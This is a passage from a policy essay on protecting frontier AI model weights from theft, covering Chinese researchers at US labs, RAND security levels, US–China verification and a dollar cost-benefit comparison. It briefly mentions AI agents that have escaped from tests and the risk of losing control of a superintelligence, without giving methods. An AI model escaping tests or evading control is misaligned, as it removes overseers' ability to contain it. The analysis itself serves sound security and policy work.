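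Using the addresses on scientific papers, Xie and colleagues also counted about 900 scientists of Chinese descent leaving American institutions in 2010 and about 2,600 in 2021. A later Stanford analysis found that departures rose 75 per cent after the Initiative began, and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. The timing is consistent with the Initiative causing the rise, but the pandemic came in the same years, and Chinese universities were getting richer and better. According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma also attributes the more recent shift among AI researchers to both push and pull, with Chinese companies now a strong attraction.

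Far fewer researchers left than considered leaving. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 AI researchers over six years that included most of the Initiative and the tensions after it, and only ten went to China. Students may have been more sensitive to these pressures. An American study by Robert Flynn and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. Most of that period came before the Initiative, so broader hostility and visa trouble must explain much of the change.

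These rates don't carry over to company labs. Professors feared prison for errors on grant forms, and their universities had often encouraged them to work with China. Lab employees agree to secrecy when they take the job, earn far more and rarely apply for federal grants. But engineers on work visas are easier to dismiss than tenured professors, and those who lose their jobs usually have about 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. The studies make it likely that treating people as suspects because of their origin drives some of them away, but we can't tell from them whether a lab would lose 2 per cent of its Chinese staff or 20 per cent.

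### Does nationality predict theft?

The strongest public warning about Chinese staff comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), a report by Gladstone AI, a company that advises the American government on AI risks. Harris and Harris say that China's Ministry of State Security pressures people abroad through their families. It may start by limiting a relative's health care or career, then seize property or imprison relatives. A senior lab researcher told them that well over half of frontier researchers were foreign-born and a "pretty high portion" were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab.

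Most of this evidence comes from unnamed sources. In one story, a power cut in Berkeley made Chinese students panic because they couldn't complete a required check-in with their handlers. Harris and Harris heard it from a former official, who had heard about a conversation with someone in charge of a dormitory. The story may be true, but students who lose internet access can panic for other reasons.

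The ministry does recruit, though. In 2017 one of its officers, Xu Yanjun, arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation to give a paid talk in Nanjing, then began asking for details of the company's engine technology. After the FBI approached the engineer, he helped lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested Xu in April 2018. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021. Xu had picked the engineer for his knowledge and his ties to China, as Harris and Harris would predict, but the case also shows that such a person can become the best source for the people trying to prevent theft.

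Statistics on convicted spies are more mixed. In a 2021 study for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Alex Nowrasteh counted people identified as spies in the United States from 1990 to 2019. The yearly rate was about one in 2.2 million among the foreign-born and one in 13.1 million among the native-born, so the foreign-born were about six times as likely to be identified as spies. But the comparison includes farm workers and children, who have no access to secrets. Immigrants are also overrepresented in technical jobs that give such access, which would raise their rate even if they were no more dishonest than their colleagues.

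Prosecutions are also an imperfect guide, because investigators find more cases where they look harder. The lawyer Andrew Kim studied defendants charged under the Economic Espionage Act up to 2020. Prosecutors alleged that 46 per cent had meant to benefit someone in China and that 42 per cent had stolen for American businesses or individuals. A lab needs a comparison of people of different nationalities with the same access, but no public study seems to have made one.

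Chinese citizenship or family in China probably makes Beijing more likely to approach someone, but how much it raises the risk of theft is unknown. Citizenship is also a poor guide to who is under pressure. Harris and Harris's sources say the ministry targets ethnic Chinese, including American citizens with relatives in China, and a rule based on citizenship would miss those Americans.

It would also miss other countries' spies. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, for allegedly hiding a recording device at the company's headquarters (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026, *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*). Alfozan had lived in the United States for more than ten years and had a green card, so even a ban on everyone covered by the deemed-export rule wouldn't have applied to him. In an earlier case, a jury convicted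 Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who had worked at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. In December, IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation that found that spies from China, Russia and the Gulf states were targeting American AI companies.

### Access by role, or exclusion by nationality

A lab can respond by limiting each person's access to what their job requires and vetting everyone in a sensitive job, or by excluding people of certain nationalities. Some arithmetic shows how differently the two approaches protect model weights.

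Suppose a lab has 2,000 researchers, all of whom can copy the weights, and 400 of them are Chinese citizens. Assume also, to favour the case for exclusion, that each Chinese citizen is ten times as likely to steal the weights as anyone else. Removing all 400 would cut the expected number of thefts by 71 per cent. Letting only 20 researchers, chosen without regard to nationality, copy the weights would cut it by 99 per cent. On average, four of those 20 would be Chinese, and replacing them with others would raise the reduction only to 99.6 per cent. The real benefit of the limit would be smaller, since an employee without permission may still find a way to copy the weights, but the lab would get most of the protection without dismissing anyone.

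Algorithmic insights are harder to protect. Hundreds of researchers need them to do their jobs, and Harris and Harris report that an expert could pass on a valuable one in ten minutes. Limiting access to 20 people would stop the research. The argument for excluding foreign researchers is strongest here, because exclusion does reduce the number of people Beijing can easily pressure. Compartmentalizing the research also helps, without sorting people by nationality, but it slows everyone down.

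Exclusion also has a large drawback that this argument tends to leave out. The 400 researchers already know the insights and would take that knowledge with them if dismissed. At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about seven of the 400 would move to China in a normal year. If the lab dismissed them all and a quarter went to Chinese companies, China would gain 100 experienced researchers at once, as many as it would normally get in about 15 years. The quarter is a guess, but people on work visas might have little choice.

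The United States has made this mistake before. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the government took away his clearance over alleged communist ties, then held him in the country for five years before letting him go to China. He became the leading figure in China's missile programme. China would probably have built missiles anyway, with Soviet help at first, but it would have done so without one of America's best rocket engineers.

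In the racing case, then, excluding researchers by nationality looks like a bad trade, even though the threat from the Chinese state is greatest there. An American lab that turns foreign researchers away gives up an advantage Beijing has struggled to match. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China has made recruiting scientists a national priority while Washington has made it harder for companies to hire them. By its count, for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one person had moved the other way. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, calls America's success in attracting such people a "capture effect".

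Access by role could drive researchers away in the racing case too. If clumsy checks raised departures by 75 per cent, as happened among scientists after 2018, our lab would lose about five more researchers to China each year. It would probably accept that loss for much safer weights. For the few jobs that involve copying weights or switching off safeguards, a lab could also reasonably consider a person's ties, such as close relatives whom a foreign government could threaten or business interests abroad. An American with a brother in a Shanghai prison would then get the same questions as a Chinese citizen. Despite their alarm, Harris and Harris also want a way to vet, clear and hire foreigners, and suggest expanding a programme that lets national laboratories do so.

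In the partner case, exclusion loses most of its benefit, because the Chinese state isn't trying to steal the weights. It would still stop a few people like Linwei Ding, who stole for their own careers, but so would limits on access that apply to everyone. Exclusion would still do its other harm, and it would also leave fewer researchers who have both studied in China and worked in an American lab. These researchers can explain each side's methods to the other and judge whether a safety claim is plausible. Nobody has measured how much trust this creates, and most researchers will never advise a diplomat. But a partner would have good reason to take a ban on its citizens as an insult, and little reason to object to rules that also apply to Americans.

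The mixed case depends more on what happens after an approach. A researcher whose mother has just had a visit from the security services can tell the lab or keep quiet. Someone who expects to lose their job for admitting it will probably keep quiet, leaving the lab with the insider it was afraid of. The lab should promise, before anyone needs it, that reporting pressure won't by itself end a career. When someone does report it, the lab should move them to less sensitive work on full pay while it investigates, and offer them a lawyer.

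## If China is a partner: what security does to cooperation

In the partner case, Beijing isn't trying to steal American weights, and both governments want to keep the most dangerous AI under control. The dialogue they agreed on in September might then lead to a binding deal, for example to withhold models above some level of hacking ability. Better security at American labs could make such a deal easier to keep, but it could also make Beijing less willing to sign.

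### Thieves outside the agreement

An agreement to withhold a dangerous model fails if somebody else gets hold of it. Suppose five American and five Chinese labs each keep such a model, and each lab has a 5 per cent chance per year of having it stolen by a gang, an angry employee or a third country. If the thefts are independent, the chance that nobody steals any of the ten models in a year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the American labs cut their risk to 1 per cent, that chance rises to 74 per cent. If the Chinese labs do the same, it reaches 90 per cent. These inputs are invented, but with any similar numbers each country is safer when the other guards its models well.

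If China were a sincere partner, it would have a selfish reason to want Anthropic and OpenAI to protect their models from theft. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a short guide for people starting security projects, lists disasters that theft could cause, including a terrorist using a stolen model to make a biological weapon and a company using one to build a superintelligence and then losing control of it. Either could kill people in China as easily as in the United States.

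According to the same guide, most of the known frontier models in China are open-weight and have no protection. Securing American models alone would therefore only delay the spread of a dangerous ability. An agreement would have to stop companies in both countries from publishing the models it covered before protection against theft could determine whether the agreement held.

### Checking what the other side is running

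Governments will also want proof that the other side is keeping its word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could get it. The paper is connected to the draft SL5 standard, whose first author is also Thiergart.

Suppose an agreement limits what a powerful model may do, such as how much AI research it may carry out by itself. Inspectors then have to monitor every running copy, because a single copy in a place they don't know about could do all the forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a particular data centre and monitoring it closely. They include weight security among the tasks governments should start early, since most verification methods still need years of development.

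But a lab's security restrains outsiders and disloyal employees, while a foreign inspector mainly worries about the lab's own bosses and government. An American lab at SL5 could still secretly copy its model's weights if its executives and the US government wanted to. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. A country puts fences and soldiers around its plutonium to stop thieves, but the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its own seals and cameras to check that the country isn't diverting it. An AI agreement would need something like those seals, perhaps a device that both sides trust to record every copy of the weights.

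Limits on data transfer could serve both security and a treaty. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry answers in text, but it can't carry the constant updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. It would also make stealing a terabyte of weights very slow. A lab that installed such limits to stop thieves would already have taken some of the steps needed for a treaty.

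Checking a ban on large training runs is harder. Inspectors would first have to find the chips, and could start looking in person as soon as governments let them in. Each data centre would keep a record of what its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun a sample of the work to check the record. For this they would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Neither country would hand over its code unless that data centre had good security.

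### Spending a lead on caution

Even without an agreement, a country that is ahead can slow down and keep some of its lead. With a seven-month lead, American labs could spend five months only on safety work and still be two months ahead. But if someone sold their best model to a Chinese company on the first day of those five months, that company would start level with them and could be five months ahead by the end. If China is a partner, its government wouldn't arrange such a theft, but an engineer like Linwei Ding might.

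Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could gain that time without giving up the American lead. His plan would first place outside evaluators in each company, then have companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally try to bring in authoritarian governments. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly recommends lengthening the American lead to gain time for managing risks, and speeding up work on technology for verifying agreements.

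Lifland expects the safety work to take many years, so he thinks the American lead is far too short to replace a deal with China. He wants an immediate pause, which would also signal to Beijing that Washington was serious. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

If Lifland is right, a secure lead is valuable in the partner case mainly as insurance. If both countries agree to slow down and Beijing later changes its mind, the United States can recover. That makes it easier for an American president to sign the agreement. But Beijing would be agreeing to stay behind, with less chance of catching up if Washington changed its mind. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. Anyone who wants to use a lead to be more cautious has to answer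 that question, since China can't see in advance how the United States will use it.

### What the nuclear precedents show

Rivals have helped each other guard dangerous things before. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads spread across several new countries, and hundreds of tonnes of poorly secured weapons material. Late that year Congress passed a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar that let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on the problem. Over the next two decades the United States paid for fences, sensors, safer railway wagons and storage buildings, and helped take more than 7,000 warheads out of service. Russia could still destroy the United States throughout that time, but Americans were safer because its plutonium was better guarded.

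The circumstances were unusual, however, because Russia was short of money and had stopped competing with the United States for world leadership. Neither is true of China in 2026. Russia also kept Americans out of its most sensitive sites. In 2001 Congress's auditors found that American teams still lacked access to about 100 of the roughly 250 buildings that needed better protection. Moscow ended most of the work in late 2014, after its seizure of Crimea had badly damaged relations.

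Warhead locks are a closer match, because the United States shared the idea while the Cold War was at its worst. In the early 1960s American engineers developed devices, later known as permissive action links, that prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without a code. American officials wanted Soviet warheads to have locks too, since a rogue Soviet officer could start a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would learn about them. The Americans shared the principle but kept secret the circuit designs, which might have helped an enemy defeat the locks. Nobody knows how much difference sharing the idea made, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons for keeping tight control of their weapons.

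In the 1990s, Chinese and American nuclear weapons laboratories began to exchange ideas about guarding nuclear material, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. The exchange collapsed soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Cooperation later resumed in a more modest form, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. Even useful security cooperation may therefore stop when one side suspects the other of spying. This is a serious risk for AI because the accusations of distillation are already public.

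Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has compared several attempts to share nuclear safety technology, argues that rivals can share simple ideas fairly easily, but that sharing complicated technology requires their engineers to work together for a long time and trust each other. Requiring two people to approve each copy of the weights is a simple idea. Confidential computing is much more complicated, and American engineers could hardly teach it without discussing the chips that the US government is trying to keep from China.

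### When a lock looks like a threat

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined why countries that want only to be safe can end up frightening each other. One country buys weapons to protect itself, its neighbour feels less safe and buys more, and neither gains. Jervis argued that the danger depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. A fort can't move, so a peaceful country can build one without alarming its neighbour. Tanks are harder to interpret, because an army can use them to hold a border or cross it.

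Beijing can't judge whether American weight security is a threat by looking at the security measures alone. It also needs some idea of what the protected model can do and how the lab intends to use it. Encryption and guards can't attack China, but the model they protect may be able to break into power stations or build a stronger successor. Cold War planners met a similar difficulty with missile defences, which only shoot down missiles but could let a country strike first and survive the retaliation.

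The measures differ a lot in how much they hide.

| Measures | What they keep from a thief | What a partner might no longer see |
|---|---|---|
| Physical login keys, fewer copies, two-person approval (SL2–SL3) | The weights | Almost nothing |
| Outbound limits, confidential computing (SL4) | The weights, even from many state hackers | Little; inspectors could use some of the same equipment |
| Isolated, shielded sites with no outside customers (SL5) | The weights, even from a top spy service | Whether a powerful model exists and what work it is doing |
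| Compartments, limits on travel and publication | Algorithmic insights | Research methods, and much of the contact between researchers |

An SL5 site would look much like preparation for a breakout, a sudden push for an advantage so large that nobody else could respond. Chinese testers couldn't measure a model that never reached customers. Even if a lab ran the site purely to keep out thieves, Beijing would have trouble distinguishing that from preparation for a breakout.

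Americans' public statements make it harder for China to trust the purpose of this security. In a paper on how competition with China might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. That policy may be sensible if China is racing, but a Chinese official who has read the paper won't easily believe that Anthropic's security is meant to stop criminals.

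There is already some evidence of alarm in China. Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview looked like a precaution to Americans, but *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites two unnamed sources who said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. Their fear was of the model's ability, however, and leaving it unguarded would hardly have calmed them. Security is responsible only for the fear that secrecy adds, which is probably close to nothing for SL3 but could be considerable for SL5.

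### How China is guarding its own models

Another worry is that Beijing will copy American restrictions, until each country knows little about the other's AI. China tightened its rules in 2026. In April its state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup with Chinese founders. New rules on overseas deals followed in early June. Over the next month, The Straits Times reported, Commerce Ministry officials discussed further steps with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. These included restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, and treating any leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence.

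On 16 October the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of banned or restricted exports, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The ministry took comments until 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, including any already under way. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions cover models with more than two trillion parameters. Foreigners could still use these models over the internet, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains, but installing one on servers abroad would count as an export.

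China's draft revision of its export-control catalogue would ban exporting technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exporting technology for finding software flaws. The official reasons sound like those of a partner. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a spokesperson said that some of these technologies could endanger everyone if non-state groups obtained them, and that the government wants AI to stay under human control. But a government that was racing might give the same reasons, and would have just as much interest in keeping its hacking tools at home.

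It is hard to tell whether any of this is imitation. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that every major economy controls such exports and that China had drawn on international practice. The talks with companies also took place around the time Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models. But China has been revising this export list since 2001, and the new rules mostly concern licences, investment and the transfer of technology. They are much closer to American export controls than to RAND's security levels. So there is a fair case that American export restrictions encourage Chinese ones, but very little evidence that guards or air gaps at American labs do.

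Some imitation would even be welcome, because an agreement to withhold the most dangerous models would be much easier to keep if Chinese companies began to guard theirs. The October draft does little to bring that about, because it exempts technology that companies have already made public and promises nearly automatic licences for future open releases. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. Beijing is tightening control over who may buy or license Chinese AI, while leaving companies largely free to release the weights to everyone.

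### Theft and sabotage

One well-known theory implies that very strong security could be dangerous in itself. The theory comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that no great power would let a rival build AI far more capable than people, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. Other powers would sabotage the project first. They could hack the training run to corrupt it, damage the power supply or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre.

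Each government knows this, so none tries an all-out dash. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would respond to specific actions, place data centres away from cities and share more information about their projects with each other.

If this theory is right, the best-protected project is also the most alarming, because rivals can't stop it. But protecting a model from theft is different from protecting it from sabotage, because a saboteur doesn't need to get a copy out. Encrypting weights and limiting outbound data make theft harder, but they don't protect a power line from damage. Backup copies at other sites help a project recover from sabotage, though they also give thieves more places to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want weights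 guarded against terrorists and other rogue actors, so they don't object to SL3.

Security begins to conflict with cooperation when labs adopt air gaps and signed code, because these keep out saboteurs as well as thieves. An SL5 lab would be very hard to disrupt quietly by hacking, so a frightened rival could only bomb it or do nothing. The lab would also be harder to watch. A spy with access to a lab's network can copy its weights, but can also report that the lab isn't about to do anything drastic, and good security prevents both.

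Critics doubt that MAIM would keep the peace. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney compared it unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, while AI improves gradually and governments may disagree about when a project has become intolerable. Governments may also fail to detect such a project. This is the main objection of the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, who argues that a decisive advance could come from a better algorithm, which satellites can't photograph. Sabotage might also delay a project by only a few months, at the risk of starting a war. Hendrycks has answered that deterrence never needed perfect information, and that rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone approves of the theory.

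The critics' points about visibility and delay seem strong, especially now that labs can make progress on many models at once. If sabotage is that unreliable, hardening a lab reduces stability less than the theory implies. But Hendrycks is surely right that governments will think about sabotage. *AI Security Priorities*, which draws on American specialists, ranks first a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems. In the partner case, the sensible response is to give Beijing a better way to find out what is going on than spying or sabotage.

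### Security that a partner can live with

The easiest step is for Washington to make clear that its security measures aren't aimed only at China. It could announce that its rules cover thieves of every kind, apply the same checks to staff from every country, and explain a new shielded building to Beijing before satellites find it. But these steps would prove little, because the United States could take them just as easily if it were racing China. The Chinese spokesperson said that October's export controls weren't aimed at any particular country, which probably did little to reassure American officials. Promises that the United States would be reluctant to make if it were racing would be more convincing, such as advance notice of large training runs or a waiting period before a new model is used to help build the next.

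#### Inspection that doesn't expose the weights

Inspectors can learn about a model without seeing its weights. The two governments could agree on a test program and check its code together. Using confidential computing, a chip would then load the model into a protected area, run the test and release only the agreed result. It would also produce a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, which changes if anyone alters them but can't be turned back into the model. Inspectors could later compare it with the fingerprint of the model in daily use to check that the lab hadn't given them a less dangerous one to test.

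Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. Beijing would also have to trust hardware that an American company designed. Even a test run honestly can miss a dangerous ability, because nobody yet knows how to test for all of them.

From 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency applied the same idea to nuclear inspections. They worked on instruments that could confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium without revealing the plutonium's shape or exact composition. The inspector would see only a green or red light. The project ended in 2002, before anyone had used the instruments in a real inspection. It shows that engineers can design such instruments but leaves open whether governments will accept them.

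People could do some of the verification while the hardware matures. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower protection are likely to be effective. Amodei regards the evaluators working inside Anthropic as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Beijing probably wouldn't trust an American team, but it might accept one that included specialists from neutral countries. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* goes further and calls for the United Nations to start work on verification that can function between rivals with little trust. Any inspector could also be a spy, so a lab should let inspectors query the model, as its own researchers with restricted access do, but never copy it.

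#### Trading advice on security

American and Chinese labs could also teach each other how to keep thieves out. Some subjects are much safer to discuss than others.

| Subject | Why a partner would want it | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| General rules, such as two-person approval | Fewer dangerous models leak from either country | Almost nothing, since RAND has published them |
| Warnings about criminal gangs | Both countries' labs can block the same attackers | How the warning lab detected the gang |
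| How AI agents have escaped from tests | Both governments fear losing control | Weak points in the lab's network; how capable its unreleased models are |
| Tamper-proof hardware | Inspectors need devices that both sides trust | Chip designs, and flaws that a spy could use |
| Alarm settings and results of test break-ins | Very little | Directions for a thief |

The first two rows are the natural ones to share first, and sharing them would resemble what McNaughton did with warhead locks. Accounts of escaped agents would also be worth sharing once the lab has fixed the flaws involved. The information in the last row should stay private even between partners.

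Even safe advice that helped DeepSeek or Alibaba keep out criminals would make it harder for the NSA to learn whether China was keeping its promises. That loss of intelligence matters most before there are any inspections. The United States could start with advice that mainly stops gangs and dishonest employees, and hold back help against state hackers until China lets inspectors in.

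## Adding it up: a worked comparison

To compare guards, lost research and stolen models, we need a common unit, and dollars per year is the obvious choice. RAND's study of algorithmic insights leaves this calculation to each organisation, and no lab seems to have published one. Most of the numbers below are invented, though they roughly fit the estimates in earlier sections. We can use them to work out what would have to be true for a level of security to pay off, but not whether it is true.

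### The formula

For one lab, one level of security and one of the cases about China:

*Net benefit per year = the sum, over all attackers, of (yearly chance of theft × share of that chance the security removes × loss if the theft happens) − yearly cost*

A level is no-regret if the result is above zero in every case. The loss includes harm to everyone, not just to the lab.

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, multiplied the same three things to judge American security spending after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model of cybersecurity investment, which economists still use, is nearly identical. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, treat the Gordon-Loeb model as mathematically equivalent to a general homeland security model.

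### SL3 with China left out

Suppose a lab at SL2 could reach SL3 for $0.3 billion a year. Criminals and insiders have a 3 per cent chance per year of stealing its weights, SL3 would cut that chance by 70 per cent, and a theft would cost $20 billion. The benefit is 0.03 × 0.7 × $20 billion, or $0.42 billion a year. Other states have a 1 per cent chance per year, SL3 would cut it by 30 per cent, and a theft would cost $30 billion, which adds $0.09 billion.

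The total is $0.51 billion, so on these numbers SL3 comes out $0.21 billion ahead even if China never tries to steal anything.

Gordon and Loeb's model offers a rough check. For the two kinds of diminishing returns they studied, the best amount to spend on security is never more than about 37 per cent of the expected loss (restated in Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*). Without China, our lab's expected loss is $0.9 billion a year, so the limit is about $0.33 billion, and the cost of SL3 is just within it.

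### SL5 and the three cases

An SL5 package costs $5 billion a year, near the top of the range of monetary costs in the section on costs. It cuts the chance of theft by criminals and insiders by 95% and the chance of theft by other states by 90%. Those reductions are worth $0.84 billion a year, so protection against China has to be worth the other $4.16 billion for the package to break even.

If a Chinese theft would cost $100 billion and SL5 removes 80 per cent of the chance, SL5 saves an average of $0.8 billion a year for each percentage point of yearly risk. It therefore breaks even when the yearly chance of Chinese theft is 5.2 per cent, or about 23 per cent over five years. A break-even figure is useful because calculating it doesn't require knowing how likely the theft is. Mueller and Stewart found that, to break even, $75 billion a year of extra homeland security spending would have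 had to stop 1,667 attacks a year costing $100 million each. Readers didn't need a forecast of terrorism to see that this was implausible, whereas a 5.2 per cent yearly chance of Chinese theft is much harder to dismiss.

This comparison uses a yearly chance of 20 per cent for the racing case. The partner case gets 2 per cent rather than zero because an agency might disobey or Beijing might change its mind. The mixed case gets 8 per cent, assuming that Chinese agencies keep trying ordinary operations while the leaders mostly hold back the top-priority ones. For the mixed case, anything from 3 to 15 per cent would be about as easy to defend.

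The table also includes an SL4 package that costs $3 billion. It removes 90% of the risk from criminals and insiders, 70% of the risk from other states and 50% of the risk from China. In this comparison, SL3 removes none of the risk from China.

| Case | Yearly chance of Chinese theft | SL3, net | SL4, net | SL5, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Chinese theft | 0% | +$0.21bn | −$2.25bn | −$4.16bn |
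| Partner | 2% | +$0.21bn | −$1.25bn | −$2.56bn |
| Mixed | 8% | +$0.21bn | +$1.75bn | +$2.24bn |
| Racing | 20% | +$0.21bn | +$7.75bn | +$11.84bn |

SL4 and SL5 both lose money in the partner case, so neither is no-regret. SL5 can still be a good hedge. For someone who thinks only the racing and partner cases are possible, it is worth buying on average unless they are more than 82 per cent sure that China is a partner.

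Moving from SL3 to SL4 is worthwhile if the chance of Chinese theft is above 4.9 per cent, and moving from SL4 to SL5 is worthwhile if it is above 6.4 per cent. In the mixed case, SL4 and SL5 are closer than they appear in the table, because most of the attacks would be ordinary operations, which SL4 is designed to stop. If SL4 removed 70 per cent of the Chinese risk in that case instead of 50 per cent, it would come out $3.35 billion ahead and beat SL5.

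The 37 per cent rule also counts against SL5 in the mixed case. Spending $5 billion fits the rule only if the chance of Chinese theft is at least 12.7 per cent. Below that, SL5 may still earn back its cost, but the rule suggests that a cheaper package would do better. The rule assumes that a lab can spend any amount, though, and some protections, such as an air gap, can't be bought in part.

### Paying only to be ready

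A lab could instead spend $0.5 billion a year to be ready to switch on SL5. If the racing case occurs, SL5 is worth $11.84 billion a year after its own costs. Preparation pays if the yearly chance of needing SL5 is above 0.5 ÷ 11.84, or about 4.2 per cent.

That figure leaves out the delay in switching on SL5, which the SL5 task force hopes to keep to six months. It also assumes that an unprepared lab would get no benefit from SL5 that year. The actual benefit of preparation is how much sooner a prepared lab would be secure than an unprepared one.

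Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario "AI 2027", assumed that a top-priority effort with government help could take a lab from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months. Preparation would then save only six months, which cuts the gain to $5.92 billion and doubles the threshold to 8.4 per cent. But Thiergart and colleagues say that a lab can't add the slowest parts at short notice. If an unprepared lab needed three years, preparation would save two and a half years and the threshold would fall to 1.7 per cent. Three years seems more likely for a lab that has to wait for new chips, so preparation probably pays off even at a chance below 4.2 per cent.

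Even a prepared lab is exposed during the six months it takes to switch over. If the chance of theft is 20 per cent a year, China would have about a one-in-ten chance of stealing the weights in that time.

Some preparation costs much less than $0.5 billion. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technology is already enough to build an SL5 site for running finished models, though its limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make it unsuitable for most work. IFP cites RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for one big enough for a large organisation. Such a site couldn't train the next model, but it could hold one that turned out to be dangerous after training. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* suggests using the trial sites for such emergencies. It puts full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions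 of dollars.

Construction delays could easily cost more than the preparation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs more than $500 million over the centre's lifetime. If that scales with size, each month of delay at a 1.2-gigawatt campus costs about $0.5 billion, as much as our lab's whole preparation budget for the year, so there is good reason to plan shielding and extra cabling before construction starts. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also finds that including security from the start is simpler and cheaper.

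### Which inputs turn the answer

SL3 passes by only $0.21 billion, so fairly small changes can make it fail. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | SL3, net | SL5 breaks even at a Chinese theft chance of |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$0.21bn | 5.2% |
| SL3 slows research by 3%, SL5 by 20% | −$0.39bn | 10.2% |
| Count only the lab's own loss, a tenth of the total | −$0.25bn | 61% |
| Open models catch up in two months, not four | −$0.17bn | 6.0% |
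| American lead over China is four months, not seven | +$0.21bn | 15.9% |
| American lead over China is 18 months | +$0.21bn | 0.8% |
| SL3 drives away 25 researchers, SL5 150 | −$0.04bn | 7.1% |
| SL5 makes a deal with China one point less likely | +$0.21bn | 7.7% |
| SL5 makes a deal with China one point more likely | +$0.21bn | 2.7% |

#### Lost research time

IFP notes that leading AI companies now use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers. A lab that spends $40 billion a year on computing would therefore spend at least $20 billion on development, so a 1 per cent slowdown would waste at least $0.2 billion, which is almost exactly SL3's margin. If SL3 slows research by a few per cent, as guessed earlier, it would not pay off.

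This is the most serious challenge to calling SL3 no-regret. But much of SL3, such as limiting who can copy the weights, may hardly slow researchers down once they have good tools for using a model without copying it. The $20 billion estimate of the loss may also be too low. Mueller and Stewart put the worst case for a nuclear explosion in a crowded city at $5 trillion. If a leaked model had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a disaster that size, the expected loss would rise by $50 billion, and SL3 would pay off even with a 3 per cent slowdown. Still, a lab that installs SL3 clumsily could well lose more than it gains.

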